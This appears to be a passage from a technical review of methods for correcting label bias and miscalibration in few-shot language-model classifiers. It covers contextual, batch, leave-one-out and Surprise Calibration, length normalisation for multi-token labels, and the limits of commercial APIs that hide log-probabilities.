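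All these tests favour BC, because the classes were exactly balanced and BC calculated its offset from the same 200 texts it then classified. Guo and Yuan regard BC as a way to find where the bias lies, not as a fix for deployed classifiers, because it needs access to the batch.

### Four labels

With four labels, the gap between BC and CC was even larger. Guo and Yuan ran seven models on AG News with 12 sets of four label names, and counted a condition as collapsed if one label got at least 70% of the predictions. BC repaired 824 of the 894 collapsed conditions (92%), while CC repaired 49 (5%). As before, "repaired" refers to the balance of the predictions, not their accuracy.

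CC may fail with four labels partly because it has to get three constants right instead of one. Label bias also seems harder to detect from outside the full task. The model's preference without any examples matched the direction of collapse in 73% of cases with two labels but only 33% with four, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

Sensible label names prevented many of the failures. With 12 or more examples, Llama-3 collapsed in none of the 15 conditions that used the labels "world", "sports", "business" and "technology", but in 10 of the 15 that used "circle", "square", "triangle" and "star".

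### A less favourable test on system logs

BC did much worse in *TriCalRAG* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, September 2026). Patel and colleagues asked language models whether five consecutive lines from a computer system's log showed an anomaly. The logs came from four systems, with 150 cases from each, half of them anomalous. They used two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, and three kinds of prompt: one without examples, one with two fixed examples, and one with the three labelled cases most similar to the case being classified. The combinations of system, model and prompt gave 24 classifiers. They called a classifier degenerate if it labelled fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the cases anomalous.

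| Prompt | Degenerate, uncorrected | With CC | With BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Three similar cases | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Neither correction did much to balance the predictions. BC's result is hard to reconcile with the label-collapse experiment, where it rebalanced every two-class classifier. Unequal classes can't explain the difference, because the logs were balanced too. Very skewed scores could explain it. If 90 cases have log-odds of +5 and 10 have −5, the average is +4, and BC still labels 90% of the cases anomalous. Patel and colleagues' implementation of BC might also have mattered, since averaging probabilities or updating the offset as cases arrive can give a different threshold. They measured only balance after the corrections, so it isn't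 clear whether accuracy changed.

Adding similar cases to the prompt eliminated degenerate predictions. In the main experiment, where the models wrote out their answers, it also raised F1 on the supercomputer and cluster logs from 0.51–0.73 without examples to 0.88–0.94. A shared offset can't adapt to each case like this. But the retrieved cases included their correct labels, and Patel and colleagues did not rule out near-duplicates, so some of the gain may come from copying the label of an almost identical case.

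The written answers also show that a single metric can make a failure look like a success. Without examples, Mistral labelled all the cloud-system cases anomalous, and its accuracy there was 50%. Always answering "anomaly" on a balanced test gives a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67 for the anomaly class, but a macro-F1 of 0.33.

Predicted shares can be misleading too. Without examples, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 51.8% of all 600 cases anomalous, almost exactly the true share, but the figure was 92% for the supercomputer cases, 86% for the cluster cases, 18% for the cloud cases and 11% for the file-system cases. If its label scores had the same pattern, BC would correct almost nothing in a batch that mixed all four systems. When texts come from several sources, checking the balance within each source would reveal this problem, and each source may need a separate offset.

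### Which kind of balance goes with accuracy

Reif and Schwartz had already found in 2024 that the answer depends on what one balances: the accuracy of the classes or their average probabilities. They gave Llama-2 7B five different sets of eight examples per task, then picked one set per task by various criteria and averaged the F1 scores:

| How the example set was chosen | Average F1 |
|---|---|
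| Highest F1 | 0.565 |
| Smallest spread in accuracy across classes | 0.553 |
| Average over all five sets | 0.470 |
| Average probabilities closest to even | 0.457 |
| Largest spread in accuracy across classes | 0.358 |

Prompts that treated the classes evenly were nearly as accurate as the best prompts. This is partly because the measure of even treatment is itself based on accuracy: it uses the accuracy of each class and divides by overall accuracy. Prompts with nearly even average probabilities were slightly less accurate than the average prompt, so even probabilities are a poor guide for choosing a prompt.

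Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Reif and Schwartz used 16 labelled texts to train a small set of added weights for each prompt. This improved performance and reduced the spread across classes but moved the average probabilities further from even.

For CC and DC, however, performance generally changed along with both bias measures. CC improved performance little or not at all and made instruction-tuned models considerably more biased. A placeholder that gives the wrong offset can therefore harm both balance and accuracy.

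Reif and Schwartz suspected that instruction-tuned models had rarely seen inputs like placeholders or strings of random words in training. Their method, leave-one-out calibration, uses the examples in the prompt instead. It removes one example at a time, scores its text with the remaining examples in the prompt, and averages the probabilities first within each class and then across classes. It then divides the model's probabilities by this average, as CC does. With 8 or 16 examples, it clearly beat CC and DC on performance and both bias measures, although accuracy remained uneven across classes on some tasks.

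### Reversing the order of the labels

Removing label bias can also make predictions more consistent. Suppose a model rates reviews from 1 to 5 and outputs 5 too often, regardless of what the number means. If 5 stands for "very positive", the model rates too many reviews as very positive. If the user reverses the scale, it rates too many as very negative. CC measures the bias separately for each version of the scale, so correcting for it should make the two sets of predictions agree more often.

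Balancing the predictions didn't restore accuracy in an August 2026 test. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* applied CC to Qwen3-8B on five datasets of reviews and tweets, with five examples per class. Without correction, accuracy averaged 55.6%, and reversing the labels changed 12.7% of the predictions. CC lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and raised the share of changed predictions by 3.3 points. The standard deviations of these effects were 4.7 and 4.6 points, so the test gives no sign of a benefit but doesn't establish that CC does harm. Three of the five datasets have a neutral class, which may be the natural label for "N/A".

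The same test included PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each label position from ten real texts, each scored with the labels in both orders. It raised accuracy by 0.9 points and the share of changed predictions by 0.7, which is also within the noise. Using real texts therefore did no obvious harm in this test, but it didn't solve the problem.

The problem remains in recent commercial models. Across ten of them, reversing the labels on SST-5 changed between 8.5% and 19.5% of predictions. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick tied for the highest.

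### Does any correction make confidence reliable?

A classifier's predictions can be balanced and correct while its confidence is wrong. In the first example of batch calibration, the correction made every predicted label correct, but the classifier assigned each one a probability of only 73%.

Overconfidence is the more common problem, and an offset doesn't correct it. The earlier classifier, which is 99% confident in every answer but right only 80% of the time, has log-odds of +4.6 or −4.6. Subtracting 1 gives +3.6 and −5.6, which lowers confidence in one label slightly and raises it in the other. Temperature scaling instead divides all the log-odds by the same number. Dividing by 3.3 gives +1.4 and −1.4, or 80% confidence in both cases, without changing any labels.

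In October 2026, Dhar and colleagues compared several methods of improving confidence. One of them, in-context calibration, is an offset method closely related to leave-one-out calibration. Both score each of the prompt's examples with that example removed, but in-context calibration averages over all the examples without first averaging within each class. The table gives results in percent for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged over eight tasks with randomly chosen examples.

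| Method | Expected calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 25.7 | 59.0 |
| In-context calibration (offset) | 27.8 | 56.2 |
| Average over five orders of the examples | 21.4 | 59.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 9.1 | 59.0 |
| CalibFormer | 7.2 | 59.0 |

The offset made both confidence and accuracy worse on average, and it lowered accuracy on six of the eight tasks. Dhar and colleagues suggest this happened because the examples weren't representative of the texts. With few examples and many classes, an average over the examples may also depend heavily on which classes appear. The comparison didn't include CC, DC or BC, so its result doesn't apply directly to them.

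CalibFormer, Dhar and colleagues' own method, is a small neural network that uses the language model's predictions for each example in the prompt, made given only the examples before it. Its inputs include the language model's two highest label probabilities, whether the model's previous answer was right, and the probability the model gave to the previous example's correct label. CalibFormer estimates the chance that the language model's answer for the new text is correct, then finds the temperature that gives the chosen label that probability.

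Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on three language models and ten tasks, then used it on other models and tasks without further training. On Gemini-2.5-flash, it reduced the average calibration error from 12.2% to 4.5%. It occasionally made the calibration of a well-calibrated model slightly worse. On one Amazon review task, for example, Qwen3.5-9B's error rose from 4.9% to 5.4%.

Reliable confidence scores don't make the answers right. On WildGuard, a safety task with 15 classes, CalibFormer cut Phi-4-mini's calibration error from 46.5% to 9.3%, but accuracy stayed at 26.4%. The new scores correctly indicated that most of the answers were probably wrong, which helps a user decide when to ask a person.

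In *Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared ways of adapting models with little labelled data, including prompting and fine-tuning, and found poor calibration in all of them. They recommend combining several predictions made with different examples or prompts, and report that selecting by maximum probability gives well-calibrated confidence without losing performance. A related approach, averaging over example orders, helped much less in Dhar and colleagues' comparison.

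The most direct evidence on CC and BC is the earlier comparison of guard models. CC's success on users' requests in that comparison suggests that an offset can improve confidence when the error is mainly a bias towards one label. A user who needs both good labels and reliable confidence can apply the offset first, then fit a temperature to the corrected scores on labelled texts. Fitting the temperature last adjusts the confidence without changing the labels, whereas applying the offset last would change the confidence again. Supervised calibration fits an offset and a slope together, but its restrictions are designed to improve the labels.

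## Changing examples, long label names and hidden scores

Storing one offset per class works only if the prompt stays the same, the label names have comparable probabilities, and the model returns those probabilities. Many practical classifiers don't meet all three conditions.

### When every text gets its own examples

Some few-shot systems build a new prompt for each text, using the labelled examples most similar to it, as Patel and colleagues did with system logs. Similar examples usually help, but the bias they introduce changes with each text.

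Batch calibration applies the same offset to every text, so it can only remove bias that all the prompts share. Suppose half the texts have prompts with mostly positive examples, which raise the log-odds of the positive label by 1.5, and the other half have prompts with mostly negative examples, which lower them by 1.5. The average shift is zero, so batch calibration corrects none of this bias.

Estimating a new offset for each prompt is possible but takes many more model calls. Contextual calibration would need three placeholder calls for every text, so classifying 300 texts would take 1,200 calls instead of 303. Batch calibration would require running ten calibration texts through each new prompt, for a total of 3,300 calls.

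Part of the shift may also reflect real evidence. If the reviews most similar to a new one are nearly all positive, the new one is probably positive too. CC can't distinguish that evidence from bias using a placeholder, so it may remove both.

### Surprise Calibration

Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, estimate the shift from the prompt itself. As a language model processes a prompt, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position, including the positions just before the example labels. Before it reaches the third label, for instance, it already has a prediction based on the third text and the first two examples. The surprise of that label is

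surprise = −log p(actual label | example text, earlier examples)

A label's surprise is 0.22 if the model gave it a probability of 80%, and 1.61 if the model gave it 20%. Tan and colleagues treat the model as revising its beliefs about the task after each example, and expect a more surprising label to change the model's class preferences more.

They tested this on four two-class datasets by adding different examples to a fixed prompt and measuring the lean with batch calibration. Among examples with the same label, more surprising ones moved the lean further towards that label. On average, though, the model leaned away from the label of the last example, the opposite of GPT-3's recency bias. On the paraphrase task MRPC, this effect faded as the prompt grew from 3 to 20 examples.

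The correction works as follows:

1. For each example in the prompt, record the log-probability of every label just before the actual label appears, and reverse the sign for the actual label. If the model gave Positive 80% and the actual label was Negative, the entries are −0.22 for Positive and +1.61 for Negative.
2. Pass these entries, in prompt order, to a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary.
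3. Add the network's output, one number per class, to the log-probabilities for the new text, and choose the label with the largest sum.

Tan and colleagues train the network on labelled texts to maximize the probability of the correct labels. The network still outputs an offset, with the sign reversed, but computes a separate one for each prompt. After training, the method needs no extra calls, because the model computes the example probabilities while it classifies the text.

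### Does tracking the prompt help?

Tan and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models on eight datasets, mostly pair tasks. Each prompt used the three examples with the highest word-overlap scores and put the most similar one last. The comparison did not include DC. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 74.1 | 77.4 |
| CC, new offset for each text | 72.8 | 78.2 |
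| BC, one shared offset | 76.5 | 78.8 |
| BC, new offset for each text | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| Abbas and colleagues' learned correction, shared | 76.8 | 79.6 |
| Surprise Calibration | 78.7 | 81.0 |

Surprise Calibration had the highest average on both models, and it beat the shared BC offset in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. CC lowered accuracy in 10 of the 16, even with a new estimate for each text.

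Surprisingly, re-estimating BC's offset for each text brought no average gain over a single offset, but the effect varied widely between datasets. With the 3B model, re-estimation raised BC's accuracy from 72.4% to 79.1% on the entailment task MNLI but lowered it from 86.7% to 77.0% on a set of YouTube comments. Each new offset came from only five texts per class, so noise in the estimates may have cancelled out the benefit of matching the offset to each prompt.

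Some of Surprise Calibration's lead over BC probably comes from its labelled data. On MRPC, where about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, BC slightly lowered accuracy, while Surprise Calibration raised it by 4.3 points on the smaller model and 5.7 on the larger one. A network trained on labelled pairs can learn how common each class is. Abbas and colleagues' correction used the same number of labelled texts, so it is a fairer comparison. Surprise Calibration led it by only 1.9 and 1.3 points.

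It is also doubtful how much surprise contributes. In one test, Tan and colleagues replaced every entry with +1 or −1, which leaves only the example labels and their order. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on SST-2, MRPC and the question-answering task QNLI, and rose from 76.3% to 77.0% on MNLI. Without any correction, MNLI accuracy was 66.8%. Most of the gain on MNLI and QNLI therefore didn't depend on the size of the surprise, although Tan and colleagues call it crucial.

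The benefit may shrink with longer prompts. On four of the harder datasets, Surprise Calibration beat BC by 0.5 points with 10 examples and 0.9 points with 15. With one or two examples, Surprise Calibration lowered the 3B model's accuracy on SST-2 by about 2 points.

The method also needs many labeled texts. The training sets ranged from 1,564 to 15,000 texts, though on the entailment task RTE, accuracy stayed above the uncorrected model's over a wide range of training sizes. Scoring all 2,490 of RTE's training texts to classify its 277 test texts would take 2,767 calls, while CC with a new offset for each text would take 1,108. Training saves computation only if the classifier handles many texts afterwards.

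### Label names of several tokens

The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For example, the probability of "very positive" is the probability of "very" times the probability of "positive" after "very". Long labels therefore tend to score low. Even if every token has a probability of 90%, an eight-token label gets only 43%.

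Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this label length bias. On a set of Yahoo questions with ten topics, Llama 3.1 8B predicted short names such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often.

Earlier calibration work mostly avoided the problem by using one-token names or scoring only the first token. The first token can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative". Renaming these classes "great" and "terrible" works, but short substitutes are hard to find for the 77 classes in Banking77, a dataset of bank customers' messages. Its classes include "card arrival" and "card delivery estimate".

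A standard remedy is length normalisation, which takes the nth root of an n-token label's probability to get the geometric mean of its token probabilities. This favours labels whose later tokens are easy to guess. Once a model has produced "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain, so "Business & Finance" gets a high average on any text. With normalisation, Llama 3.1 chose that label too often.

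Normalised contextual calibration combines the two corrections. It normalises the label's probability on the real text and on the placeholders, then divides the first by the second. Suppose a customer asks when a new card will arrive, and the model gives the two labels below these invented probabilities:

| Score | "card arrival" (2 tokens) | "balance not updated after cheque or cash deposit" (8 tokens) |
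|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean per token, customer's message | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean per token, placeholder | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Full probability on the message | 0.30² = 0.09 | 0.70⁸ = 0.058 |
| CC on full probabilities | 0.09 / 0.01 = 9 | 0.058 / 0.0039 = 14.8 |
| Normalised CC | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 | 0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4 |

The full probability is higher for the right label, but partly because that label is short. Length normalisation alone gives the wrong label (0.70 against 0.30), and so does CC on full probabilities. Only the last row compares how much the message raised each label's probability per token.

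CC probably fails on long labels because differences in probability compound across tokens. If each token of an eight-token label is 40% more probable on the real text than on the placeholder, the whole label is 14.8 times more probable. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense instead attribute the failure to the tiny probability that a long label gets on a placeholder, but CC's division would cancel this out if the label were equally improbable on the real text.

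With a single placeholder, the logarithm of the normalised score is

(1/n) × [ log p(y | x, C) − log p(y | placeholder, C) ]

The method therefore applies an offset and then a slope of 1/n. The length of the label name determines this slope, whereas supervised calibration has to learn its slopes from labelled examples.

### What normalisation changed

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense tested eight datasets with 4 to 150 classes, using five examples per prompt. They applied the normalisation to DC and BC as well. These are macro-F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with the normalised version after the slash:

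| Dataset | Classes | Uncorrected | CC | DC | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 5 | 42.3 | 23.9 / 38.2 | 23.5 / 44.2 | 33.2 / 49.5 |
| DBPedia | 14 | 83.4 | 1.0 / 92.5 | 1.0 / 92.3 | 1.0 / 92.0 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 37.8 | 0.1 / 59.5 | 0.1 / 64.4 | 2.8 / 61.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 55.9 | 1.0 / 73.1 | 2.1 / 75.5 | 3.4 / 73.4 |
| Average of eight | | 54.2 | 15.4 / 63.5 | 17.7 / 65.6 | 22.2 / 65.9 |

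A classifier that gives every text the same label scores 1.0 on DBPedia. These collapses show what happens when someone extends contextual calibration to whole labels in the obvious way. They don't count against the published method, because Zhao and colleagues scored only the first token. Once the scores were normalised, the three methods' averages differed by only 2.4 points, so the choice between placeholders, random words and real texts mattered much less than the normalisation.

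Normalised CC still lowered the score by 5.8 points on AG News and 4.1 on SST-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that the prompts for these datasets already showed the model every label, which made correction unnecessary. But normalised BC raised the score by 7.2 points on SST-5, so correction could still help there. A poor placeholder is a more likely explanation, especially as one of the SST-5 labels is "neutral".

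### Which models return label probabilities?

Users who run an open-weight model themselves can read the probability of every label, but the main commercial providers restrict access to these probabilities, especially for models that reason before answering.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore never return log-probabilities.

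Access to token probabilities can be incomplete even without reasoning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that OpenAI's interface typically returns only the 20 most likely tokens, which is enough for "yes" and "no" but not for 77 classes. A developer classifying texts reports in the OpenAI forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the list of log-probabilities came back empty whenever the model had to answer in a fixed data format.

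Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface for using Claude models with OpenAI's software. The interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

For Google's Gemini models, the evidence comes from users. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1 returned log-probabilities until requests for them suddenly failed. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether the lack of log-probabilities was a bug and was told that the models were working as intended and that the 3.X series no longer returns them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, but this one matches what both users saw.

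Reasoning would complicate calibration even if providers returned every probability. If r is the text of the model's reasoning, the probability of a label is

p(y | x, C) = Σ_r p(r | x, C) × p(y | x, C, r)

A single run shows only the last factor, the probability of the label given the reasoning, for one reasoning text r. Once the model has written that a review is clearly negative, the label "Negative" is almost certain. If the log-odds of "Positive" at that point are −8, subtracting an offset of 2 doesn't change the predicted label. Any label bias has probably already influenced the reasoning, so measuring it requires many runs.

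### Working from sampled answers

A user who sees only the model's answers can ask the same question several times and count how often each label appears. If 8 of 10 answers are Positive, the estimated probability of Positive is 80%. Batch calibration can then use these estimates in place of the hidden probabilities.

In the earlier batch of 100 reviews, the 50 positive ones have log-odds of +3 and the 50 negative ones +1. With exact probabilities, BC raises accuracy from 50% to 100%. If the probabilities are instead estimated from ten answers per review, the average share of Positive is about 84%, so BC labels a review Positive if at least nine of its ten answers are Positive. This gives an expected accuracy of about 86% and takes 1,000 calls instead of 100. Fifty answers per review would raise the expected accuracy to about 99%.

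Sampling works much less well for a collapsed classifier. Suppose the model answers Positive 99.9% of the time for positive reviews and 99% of the time for negative ones. If we sample ten answers per review, about 99% of the positive reviews and 90% of the negative ones will get ten Positives. The counts will be nearly all tied, even though the exact probabilities would separate the two groups perfectly.

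Anthropic's compatibility interface returns one answer per request, so each sample needs its own call. Newer Claude models also reject values below 1 for temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. This isn't a problem here, because lower temperatures would exaggerate the differences between the labels' probabilities. These models also fix another setting, top-p, at 0.99, which is a bigger limitation. It removes the least likely continuations, so a label with a probability below 1% may never appear.

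### How much bias remains in large models

Researchers can look for label bias in a commercial model even if they see only one answer per text. The label-reversal test on ten commercial models and Claude Haiku 4.5's lopsided answers on system logs both suggest that some label bias remained in 2026, but neither result isolates it. Borderline texts can change label for other reasons, and the logs may have misled the model about what counts as an anomaly.

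Label bias can be checked more directly in open models. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, an offset still reduced the bias of the largest models, so their size had not eliminated it.

Larger models can still have substantial label length bias. Llama 3.1 70B scored 36.2 on Banking77 without correction, slightly below the 8B model's 37.8, and normalised CC raised its score to 56.6. Across the eight datasets, the correction raised the 70B model's average macro-F1 from 56.5 to 64.5, a gain of 8.0 points, compared with 9.3 for the 8B model. However, it lowered the 70B model's scores on AG News, SST-5 and Yahoo by 4 to 10 points, so a user can't assume that a given correction will help.

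### Free-form answers

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Self-Improving In-Context Learning*, argue that existing output calibration methods work only for classification because they require a known set of labels. A classifier chooses between the same few labels for every text, so the user can estimate a bias for each one. Summaries and explanations aren't chosen from a fixed list, and the exact wording of one may suit only one text, so its average probability over other texts is a poor measure of bias.

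The restriction has an exception, since Zhao and colleagues applied CC to the first token of short free-form answers. But the first token rarely determines a longer answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add that fluent sentences have a high probability whatever the input, so dividing by that probability would penalise them.

Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model, and leave the output scores unchanged. Their method tries small random changes to the examples' embeddings and shifts them in the direction that makes the example answers more probable. Like Surprise Calibration, it uses the model's predictions for answers already in the prompt, but it needs no label set or additional labelled data.

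They tested it on 12 tasks built largely from random strings, so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Average accuracy rose from 67% to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B, from 65% to 72% for Qwen3-4B and from 45% to 48% for Gemma 2-2B, and accuracy didn't fall on any task. These gains come from the models responding better to the examples in general, so they don't measure how much label bias the method removes.

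One of the tasks, Duplication Check, has only two possible answers, which allowed a direct comparison with CC. CC lowered Llama's accuracy from 69% to 60% and Qwen's from 73% to 60%, while the embedding method raised them to 76% and 75%. The embedding method requires access to the embeddings as well as the log-probabilities, and it took up to about a minute per text.
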